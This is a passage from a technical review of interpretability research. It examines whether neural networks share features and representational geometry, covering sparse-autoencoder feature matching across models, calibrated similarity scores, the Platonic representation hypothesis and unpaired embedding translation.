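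Wang and colleagues partly correct for this. For each Pythia feature, they subtract its best correlation in the other Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba, so each feature, simple or complex, serves as its own reference. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features and lay between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. This is good evidence that changing the architecture lowers the correlations little more than changing the seed does. The difference can't show how much of the similarity is trivial, because a feature that merely repeats the input will score near 1 in both comparisons and get a difference near zero.

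Matching features also don't show that two models compute in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested that separately for one simple behaviour. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, language models tend to predict B. Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads, but Mamba has no attention heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the running state of one Mamba layer at a time with the state from a text in which a different token followed A. This lowered the score of B by 8 to 10 points in layer 17 and by at most about 2 in any other layer. They traced the effect to a step that blends neighbouring tokens before they enter the state, and concluded that both architectures store what followed A and look it up when A returns. This is evidence of algorithmic universality in Gurnee and colleagues' sense, though it comes from inspecting the two mechanisms, not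 from a similarity score.

### Paired features and the arrangement of their decoder vectors

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also paired features by activation, but used the pairs as the starting point for a second comparison. They studied models with the same tokenizer, such as Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. Their procedure has three steps:

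1. For each feature of one SAE, find the feature of the other SAE whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
2. Discard unsuitable pairs, then put the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs into two matrices, so that row 12 of each matrix belongs to the same pair.
3. Compare the two matrices with SVCCA, the version of CCA that first drops directions with little variance, and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of rows in each matrix and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

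The rows in the last step are features, whereas in every earlier use of such scores they were inputs. Lan and colleagues therefore make one claim about features and another about subspaces or geometry. The first step supports the claim that both models have features that are active on the same tokens. The third step supports the claim that the paired features are arranged in similar ways in the two activation spaces. The first claim can be true without the second. Two models might both have a feature for cats and a feature for dogs, with decoder vectors that nearly coincide in one model and are at right angles in the other. Lan and colleagues saw something like this in their own data, where a set of pairs with a fairly high average activation correlation, such as 0.6, could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

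The baseline for the second claim pairs the same features at random. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 with the real pairs and averaged 0.009 with random ones. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Like shuffling the inputs, random pairing removes only the correspondence between the two sets. The real pairing used only activations and tokens, so the gap shows that features with similar activations also have something in common in the directions of their decoder vectors.

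How much they have in common is a separate question. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for particular topics, with a random baseline for each group. These baselines indicate what the SVCCA score measures, because they closely follow the expected size of the correlation between two unrelated variables over *n* rows, which is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$. The table shows the groups for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m.

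| Topic | Feature pairs | SVCCA, real pairs | SVCCA, random pairs | $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If the score averaged the canonical correlations of even two directions from each model, the random figures would be about 50% higher. The score therefore seems to compare a single direction from each model, presumably the one along which the decoder vectors vary most. If so, an SVCCA of 0.70 means that features far along the main direction in one model tend to be far along it in the other. The score does not measure the remaining two thousand or more dimensions.

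RSA does use all the dimensions, and it is the right score for the paper's hypothesis that the feature spaces are similar up to a rotation. An exact rotation would give an RSA of 1, but the best layers of the two Gemma 2 models reach about 0.2. That figure may understate the similarity, because most decoder vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The distances between them are therefore almost equal, and small disturbances can reorder them. Still, the evidence for a shared geometry of features is weaker than the SVCCA scores suggest.

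The results also concern only a minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no shared word among their top five tokens, and features matched to the same partner as another feature. That left 10% to 30% of the pairs, typically 20%. They explain that punctuation features may respond to different contexts that end in the same mark. This is reasonable, but they adopted the filter partly because it raised the scores. In one test with two SAEs on the same small model, removing the features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing those for seven other tokens chosen at random did not change the score.

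The text sample for the Gemma models was also small, at 22,500 tokens. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 fires about 100 times in the million tokens used for Pythia and Mamba, but only about twice in the Gemma sample. By the formula above, such features can easily match by chance. The filter for shared words won't remove these matches, because the token on which both features happened to fire appears on both lists.

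Unlike Wang and colleagues, Lan and colleagues tested an untrained model. They randomized all of Pythia-70m's weights except its token embeddings, trained SAEs on the result, and compared them with SAEs on the trained Pythia-70m. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. This suggests that their method detects more than features of the input text. But they trained the SAEs for this test on only 100 million tokens. SAEs of the same quality on the *same* trained model, differing only in seed, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 between corresponding layers, so some of the low similarity to the random model must come from poor SAEs.

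### Using one model's SAE on another model

If two models' activations differed only by a rotation, we could rotate the second model's activations into the first model's axes and use the first model's SAE on them, without training a second SAE. McCann (2026) tried this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds and on a very small transformer trained to check whether brackets match.

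Without a rotation, the SAE failed. From the third layer of Pythia-70m onwards, the average share of variance it explained in another seed's activations was negative, which means that a constant would have been a better reconstruction. McCann then took the activation matrices *X* and *Y* of the two models on the same tokens, centred them, and found the rotation that brings *Y* closest to *X*:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\; \lVert YR - X\rVert_F .$$

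This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its exact solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$. After this single correction, the first model's SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other models' activations.

The fitted rotations look random. For any rotation in *d* dimensions, $\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so a random rotation's distance from the identity should be about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32.00 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. McCann measured an average of 31.99. The eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations. This agrees with the earlier evidence that vision transformers do not share axes in the class-token vector, which also passes from block to block. The randomness doesn't show that the models share a geometry, because a rotation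 fitted to two unrelated sets of activations would look random too.

One of McCann's own controls weakens the evidence for shared geometry that the restored reconstruction seems to provide. On the small transformer, the SAE explained 98% to 99% of the variance in another seed's rotated activations, but it also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Because the SAE reconstructs noise almost as well as real activations, good reconstruction is only weak evidence that its features have the same meaning in another model. The rotation may mainly align the directions of greatest variance.

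McCann also measured whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models, which is a better test. By the derivation above, an exact rotation would give a correlation of 1 for every feature. On Pythia-70m, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. With the rotation, 15% to 51% of features exceeded 0.5. The rotation clearly helps, but McCann's conclusion that it accounts for most of the difference between seeds holds for reconstruction but not for individual features. These correlations are well below the 0.76 that Wang and colleagues found for two Pythia seeds, though the two tests aren't equivalent. Wang and colleagues trained new SAEs on the second model and matched each feature to its best partner, while McCann applied fixed features that had never been adjusted to the second model.

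Lan and colleagues paired SAE features by activation correlation, which they describe as Bricken and colleagues' approach, and used decoder vectors only afterwards, with scores that allow for a rotation. Wang and colleagues also matched features by activation. Paulo and Belrose used decoder cosines, but within a single model, where the axes are the same. McCann's claim that studies of SAE universality, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Lan and colleagues, have relied almost entirely on the cosine between decoder vectors therefore needs correcting.

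Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with its main claim. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia-70m seed, the best-matching decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers. McCann takes this to mean that the decoders match between models while the encoders do not. But if the activations differ by a random rotation, the decoder vectors must rotate too in order to reconstruct them, and the best cosines should be below 0.2. A likely explanation is that the SAEs shared a seed, as in the pruning study, and stayed similar because they may have changed little during training. McCann used only 65,536 tokens of activations per model, and doesn't say whether the SAEs shared a seed.

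### One dictionary for several models

All of these studies train SAEs on one model at a time and look for correspondences afterwards. Other researchers train a single dictionary on several models at once, so feature 12 is the same feature in every model by definition. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, which learn one dictionary for several sets of activations, often those of a model before and after fine-tuning. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs for vision models in 2025. During training, a randomly chosen model supplies the feature activations for each batch, and each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from them.

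*SharedSAE* applies the idea to four language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with one to two billion weights. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same 32,768 features. Because the models split text into different tokens, the method compares activations only at points where all four have processed the same text. In about half of the training steps, it adds up the four models' normalised feature activations and uses the 128 features with the highest totals for every model. In the other steps, the set of features for all four comes from one randomly chosen model. An additional loss term trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations from the other models' feature activations.

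Sharing the dictionary only slightly reduces the variance explained. With one model running alone, the shared SAE explains 80.3% on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs. It is less clear whether the models already had the shared features or whether training the shared SAE created the agreement.

Forcing models to use the same features can produce high correlations by itself. Suppose the training method makes a feature active on the same small share of tokens in two models, and its strengths on those tokens are completely unrelated, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in both. Over all tokens, including the many zeros, the correlation is about

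$$r \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2} ,$$

which is 0.8 when $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$.

One control is to let each model select its features alone. *SharedSAE* reports that all four models then select the same 59 of their 128 features on a typical token, and that the median correlation between models is 0.785, which is 1.8 times the figure for separately trained SAEs matched afterwards. For each feature, the paper also lists the 50 tokens that activate it most in each model. The four lists had a median of 31.5 tokens in common, compared with 13.5 for separate SAEs. The control matters because this overlap can depend on the models selecting features together. With SPARC, an earlier method for joint training, the median overlap was 34 tokens when the models selected together and zero when they selected alone. *SharedSAE* attributes this drop mainly to Gemma, which used only about a quarter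 of SPARC's dictionary when selecting alone.

Selection alone doesn't settle the question, because the encoders have already been trained to agree. A second control removes the part of the loss that rewards agreement. In an earlier configuration of *SharedSAE*, removing the term for reconstructing one model's activations from another's lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698 and the overlap among the top 50 tokens from 20 to 10. Part of the agreement therefore came from that term. With or without it, the SAE reconstructed each model's own activations about 94% as well as separate SAEs do.

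This suggests that each model has many dictionaries that work almost equally well, as the instability across SAE seeds also implies, and that joint training selects dictionaries that are similar across models. This selection is limited, because a model's encoder can only compute a feature from information in that model's activations.

In a third test, *SharedSAE* trains the dictionary on three of the models and freezes it, so the dictionary can't adapt to the fourth. The test then fits only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth model, using the features that the first three select as targets. On average, the added model reached 97.9% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE, and its features correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start. But because the new encoder learns to reproduce the other models' features, the result shows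 that the new model contains the information needed to compute them, which is closer to a claim about subspaces. An SAE trained on the new model alone might divide the same information into different features.

Two further controls would better distinguish features the models share from features the joint dictionary imposes on them. The first is to add a model with random weights, which would still carry some information about the text it processes. If it fit the joint dictionary nearly as well as a trained model, high agreement would be weak evidence that training produces the same features in different models. The second is to fine-tune one model to learn something the others lack, then check whether the joint dictionary keeps a feature for that model alone or merges it with an unrelated feature of the others.

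The shared features agree less in how strongly they influence the models' outputs than in when they are active. *SharedSAE* scored this influence for labelled features in each model, and the scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

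## The Platonic representation hypothesis and what its measures can show

Studies of SAE features compare columns, one feature's activations at a time, but the best-known claim that networks converge concerns only the rows. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to the training data. A photograph and a sentence can come from the same event, and a network that models either kind of data well enough should recover the same underlying structure.

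Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function *f* that turns each input into a vector, and describe it by its kernel, the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs. In terms of the activation matrix *X*, the kernel is a sum over units:

$$K = XX^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{p} x_i x_i^\top .$$

Rotating an activation matrix $X$ by any rotation $Q$ leaves its kernel unchanged, since $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$, so this definition ignores the units and their axes. It ignores nothing else, because if two layers of equal width have exactly the same kernel on a set of inputs, a rotation turns one activation matrix into the other. But the main experiments use mKNN, the share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, which ignores much more than the axes.

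### Why the kernels should agree

Huh and colleagues suggest that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of these, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about which representation networks should converge to.

The argument assumes an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. A network sees pairs of pictures, some from events close together in time and some drawn at random, and learns vectors whose inner products separate the two kinds of pair. Under mild conditions, the best solution is

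$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c ,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of $x_a$ and $x_b$, and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two pictures. If two pictures occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, it is log 10, or about 2.3.

A second network learns from the sentences in the same way. Since each event has one picture and one sentence, two sentences occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures do. The two kernels are therefore equal, except that the constant *c* may differ. The constant cancels when we compute distances:

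$$\lVert f(x_a)-f(x_b)\rVert^2 = K_{aa} + K_{bb} - 2K_{ab} .$$

So the theory predicts that the distance between any two inputs in the vision network exactly equals the distance between the corresponding inputs in the language network. This is the stronger version of a geometric claim, and even a perfect mKNN score would not confirm it. The theory makes no prediction about individual units, since any rotation of *f* also solves the equation.

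Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no picture at all. They accept that the proof doesn't cover such cases and suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share may limit how far their representations can align.

### Images and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more neighbours in common. But the models also differed in architecture and training data. Seventeen were vision transformers trained on large collections of photographs or captioned images, and the rest were ResNets, many trained on synthetic images. If the transformers make up most of the capable group, as seems likely, some of the similarity within that group may come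 from the models' architecture and data.

The main experiment compares vision models with language models, which have no inputs in common. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, giving each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model, and treated the two as the same item. They took the class-token vector from each layer of the vision model and the average of all token vectors from each layer of the language model. They computed mKNN with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest score.

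Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger vision models also aligned better. CLIP, a family of vision models that learn from captioned images, had the highest scores, as expected.

The highest score was only about 0.16, so an image and its caption have on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference. But the score is well above the chance level of *k* / (*n* − 1), about 0.01 here. If we treat the inputs as independent, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the best of a thousand unrelated layer pairs would typically score only about 0.013.

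The choice of mKNN affects the result. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. To see why, they built a hybrid score, CKNNA, which restricts CKA to inputs that are near each other in both networks. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. This could mean that networks agree mostly about which inputs are close. But the researchers chose mKNN after CKA had given a weak result, so an independent check was needed.

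### Chance similarity from width and depth

Gröger and colleagues ran such a check. More capable language models are usually wider and deeper, and greater width or depth can raise a similarity score even when the networks have nothing in common.

For CKA, the chance level for two layers of random noise with *d* units each is about *d* / (*n* + *d*), as the first section noted. Each accidental covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is tiny, but there are $d^2$ of them, so they add up in wide layers. If *r* = *d*/*n*, the chance level is *r* / (1 + *r*), or roughly *r* when *d* is much smaller than *n*.

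Width also inflates the score when two layers are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the shared signal. In their example, each unit is part shared signal and part private noise. If CKA is *c* with unlimited inputs, it is about (*c* + *r*) / (1 + *r*) with *n* inputs. The table shows this inflated score for 1,024 inputs, at widths spanning the range in Huh and colleagues' experiment.

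| Units in each layer | CKA, unrelated layers | CKA, related layers (*c* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Raw CKA is far higher for two very wide, unrelated layers than for two narrow, related ones. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary along fewer directions than noise does. It also depends on the widths of both layers. With a vision layer of 1,024 units, widening the language layer from 2,048 to 8,192 units raises the chance level from 0.58 to 0.67. A plot of raw CKA against language model size can therefore slope upwards even if the models have learned nothing in common.

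The chance level of mKNN depends on *k* and *n*, which the researchers choose, not on layer width. This is an advantage of mKNN, although Huh and colleagues chose it for a different reason.

Greater depth can raise chance scores because deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. Gröger and colleagues show that, with *M* pairs, the highest chance score exceeds the average by an amount at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 300 pairs to 3,000 raises this bound by less than a fifth, so width is probably the bigger problem for CKA in this experiment.

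To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues use the shuffling procedure described earlier, with the same new order for every layer of one model. Let $\tau$ be the 95th percentile of the best-pair scores from the shuffles, with the true score included among them. For a score *s* with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right) .$$

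In the example above, this nearly undoes the width effect. If we use the average chance score *r* / (1 + *r*) for $\tau$, the result is

$$\frac{\dfrac{c+r}{1+r}-\dfrac{r}{1+r}}{1-\dfrac{r}{1+r}} = c ,$$

so all three related pairs in the table get 0.25. The true threshold is slightly higher than the average, which makes the calibrated score slightly lower. Subtracting the chance level without rescaling would not be enough, because the widest pair would then score only 0.03.

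### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
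| Procrustes (distance after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Width and depth therefore accounted for much of the trend in the two global scores, but not for the trend in shared neighbours. A score can rise steadily by tiny amounts, so the raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA is consistent with Huh and colleagues' "very weak trend".

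Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, but it's unclear whether a weak trend remains. The 204 model pairs include only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation below about 0.58 isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so the calibrated correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are compatible with a weak trend or with none. Calibration also can't restore the precision lost by testing layers of up to 8,192 units on 1,024 inputs. A test with many more image–caption pairs would lower the chance level of CKA and make a small global trend easier to detect.

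They also tested whether the networks agree on distances between nearby inputs, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs. It showed no alignment after calibration. The networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. A comparison of video models with language models gave similar results, though agreement on neighbours showed a clear trend only for the larger video models.

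Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They regard it as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because networks with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbours. Their reasoning is fair, but the narrower claim does not include the equal distances that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument predicts.

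### Which inputs are close, and how close

The word "local" in the narrower claim may be misleading. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mKNN is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and uses it. Comparing the two can't show which difference matters, so the paper adds a score that is global but ignores the size of distances.

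The new score uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. For *n* inputs the tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that the two networks' trees have in common. In the worked example, the two single units with values 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 1, 10, 1000 have the same tree, because the links join each input to the next one along the line. Their score is 1, although their CKA is 0.84.

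After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance on both mKNN and tree overlap, and both scores generally rose with model capability. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. You et al. conclude that the shared structure extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

But the high correlation has a simpler explanation. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Two inputs can be each other's nearest neighbour and share a link, so 1,024 inputs produce at least 512 such links, more than half of the 1,023 in the "global" tree. The tree also contains little information about how distant groups are arranged. If the inputs form two well-separated clusters, only one link joins them. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. A rank correlation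 over all the distances, like the RSA score that Lan et al. applied to decoder vectors, would test the global order more thoroughly.

The other half of the study is more informative. You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours and shared tree links, but reduced the credit for each one when the two networks disagreed about its length. If the normalised distances are $D_X$ and $D_Y$, a shared link counts for

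$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_X - \log D_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right) ,$$

where $\tau$ now sets how strict the comparison is. A link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other keeps 91% of its weight at $\tau = 1$, 39% at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost none at $\tau = 0.01$. On average, the calibrated scores fell as follows.

| Strictness, $\tau$ | Share of the mKNN score left | Share of the tree score left |
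|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fall almost together. You et al. infer that the distinction between which inputs are related and how far apart they are matters more than the distinction between local and global structure.

The fall to about 5% mostly reflects how strict the test is. Suppose the differences between log distances follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.16, or a discrepancy of about 17%. The average weight is then 1 / (1 + 0.16/$\tau$), which gives 86%, 38% and 6% at the three settings, very close to the mKNN column. So for the neighbours the networks share, their distances seem to differ by roughly a sixth. Whether that is good agreement depends on how much distances vary among a network's nearest neighbours. If they vary little, even unrelated networks would show a difference this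 small.

You and colleagues note that a stricter test must lower the scores, so they rely more on the trend with capability, which also flattened as $\tau$ fell. Some of the flattening may be noise, since only a few near-exact coincidences still count at the strictest settings. The small number of coincidences could also explain the one clear difference they found between the local and global scales. At $\tau = 0.0001$, 89.7% of model pairs remained above chance on the local score, mKNN, but only 40.2% did on the global tree score. The tree starts with 1,023 links and mKNN with 10,240 neighbour entries, so the tree score has much less data left.

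### Translating embeddings without paired texts

To compute any of the scores so far, we have to know which rows correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the correspondence can be found from the shape of the data alone. They used text embedding models, which turn each passage of text into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They trained a translator between two models' spaces using the vectors of a million passages from each model, with no passages in common.

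The translator, vec2vec, maps each model's vectors into a common space and from there into the other model's space. Its training combines several requirements:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- A vector that passes through the common space and back into its own model's space should also return unchanged.
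- The inner products between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator by translating the vector of a new passage and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors in the other space belonged to the same passage. They used five text models, three built on the network BERT and two on other networks. They also tried CLIP's text vectors.

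| Translation | Model pairs, each direction counted | Cosine with the correct vector | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built on BERT | 6 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 99% to 100% |
| Different underlying networks | 14 | 0.74 to 0.87 | 82% to 100% |
| Different underlying networks, medical records | 14 | 0.66 to 0.85 | 1% to 60% |
| To or from CLIP | 10 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0% to 72% |

The first row is weak evidence because the BERT-based models already share much of their geometry and their axes. Even without translation, the correct passage ranked first at least 99% of the time. The second row is stronger evidence because vec2vec usually found the right passage among thousands, while untranslated vectors performed no better than chance.

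The cosines don't reliably show whether passages were matched correctly. They barely differ between the second and third rows, although the share of correct matches falls sharply. For one pair of models, a baseline that matched almost every passage wrongly reached the same average cosine as vec2vec, 0.83. In some embedding spaces most vectors point in similar directions, so even a wrong match has a high cosine.

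Successful unpaired translation shows that the two models' clouds of vectors share irregularities, and that the clouds are irregular enough to have one best fit. A similarity score can't show this. In the worked example, the square and its turned copy have a CKA of 1 when the pairing is known, but without the pairing nobody could tell which corners match, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The translated vectors also keep usable content. For some model pairs, an existing method for reconstructing text from embeddings recovered some information about as many as 80% of a sample of 50 emails, as judged by a language model.

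The result has limits as evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. Jha and colleagues call their version the "strong" hypothesis because it requires translation without pairs, but it covers only models with the same objective and the same kind of data. Training shapes the distances between these models' final vectors, so agreement is more likely there than in a hidden layer. Even the CLIP test uses text, not images. The passages for both models came from the same collection, and training the translator was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. When they reduced the number of vectors from one model from a million to 50,000, translation still worked for the pair they tested, but with 10,000 it almost entirely failed.

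Another way to go beyond a similarity score is to connect two networks and test whether the combination works. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. They argue that similar neighbourhoods don't establish that one network can use another's representation, so they joined early layers of one trained network to later layers of another, trained only a small adapter between them, and measured whether the combination could still plan. Several pairs of capable models could still plan when joined this way, with a limited loss of performance. Neighbour overlap rose during training for most networks that received their input from vision transformers, but stayed low for one that received it from a ResNet.

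### Shared neighbours, neurons and features

None of this is evidence that networks share neurons. A rotation can destroy every match between single units without changing CKA, mKNN or tree overlap, and a vec2vec translator or a trained adapter can learn to undo the rotation. Kapoor and colleagues found shared geometry but no sign of shared axes in class-token vectors, the same kind of vector that Huh and colleagues used.

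Shared neurons are also weak evidence that two models have similar kernels. Huh and colleagues cite "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns in several vision models, as support for convergence. Since the kernel is a sum over units, each shared unit adds a similar term to both kernels. But a few shared units can't make the kernels alike if the other units contribute most of the variance. In the GPT-2 models, about 1% to 4% of neurons recurred, so the kernels could be similar or quite different.

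If two layers have exactly the same distances between inputs, the best SAE dictionary for one is a rotated copy of the best dictionary for the other. The equal kernels that Huh and colleagues' theory predicts would therefore imply matching features, apart from the differences that SAE seeds produce. But the experiments support agreement about neighbours, which is not enough to imply that features match.

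For example, suppose network A places 100 inputs at equal steps along a straight line, and network B places the same inputs at equal steps around a half circle. Every input has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, and the minimum spanning trees are identical, so both scores are 1. Network A's activations vary in only one direction, and an SAE can reconstruct them with two features, one for each half of the line. An SAE on network B that allows one active feature per input does better with many features, each active on its own short stretch of the arc, and very few of these features have counterparts in A.

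Equal geometry also doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features are meaningful in either network. Under the Platonic hypothesis, representations are the same up to some transformation. Dictionary methods such as SAEs also assume that the shared representation is sparse, meaning that each input involves only a few of its dimensions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats this as a separate assumption, and two networks could have the same geometry without satisfying it.

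In practice, networks that learn more of the same features might still share more neighbours. Researchers could test this by measuring both on the same pairs of models and checking whether pairs with higher mKNN also have more matching features than model size and SAE seeds would predict.

### What the networks are converging on

Some critics accept the alignment but object to the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the probability distribution behind the data isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Huh and colleagues' theory gives convergence a more definite endpoint, the kernel of pointwise mutual information. This answers the objection in the theory's idealised world, but not for real images and captions, where its assumptions fail.

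Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem that would remain even if two networks' representations aligned perfectly. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what makes a mental state represent dogs if a horse seen in poor light can trigger it too. The state correlates with dogs, with the broader category "dogs or badly lit horses", and with a certain pattern of light on the retina. Correlation alone can't determine which of these it represents. For the same reason, comparing the kernels of two networks that group the same photographs together can't determine what either network represents.

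Landau and Keren suggest that content depends partly on how the rest of a system uses a state, and recommend studying which components of a network do what. A kernel contains no components, so following this recommendation means returning to units, features or other parts that a researcher can change and observe. Landau and Keren also present Gröger and colleagues' findings as an instance of Fodor's problem, but calibration tests whether two networks agree by chance. A score that passes this test doesn't establish what either network represents.

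The best defense of the hypothesis is that it concerns the information networks share, not their neurons or SAE features. Two networks can hold the same information about the world along different axes, and a kernel is a sensible way to describe what they share. Huh and colleagues reported the weak CKA trend themselves, and the trend in their chosen measure persisted after calibration. They also claimed that networks *are converging*, so a low score today doesn't count against them if it keeps rising. Defenders can also point out that a caption contains only part of what is in its image, which would lower the score between the two. Alignment increased when Huh and colleagues used longer, more detailed captions.

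This reply answers the objection that the hypothesis fails to predict matching neurons. It defends the claim of a shared statistical model of reality less well, because the theory behind that claim predicts equal distances, and the calibrated evidence for those is weak. Defenders can argue that the distances differ because the captions leave out information. If so, more detailed captions should raise calibrated CKA as well as the number of shared neighbours. The original caption experiment predates calibration, so it can't test this.
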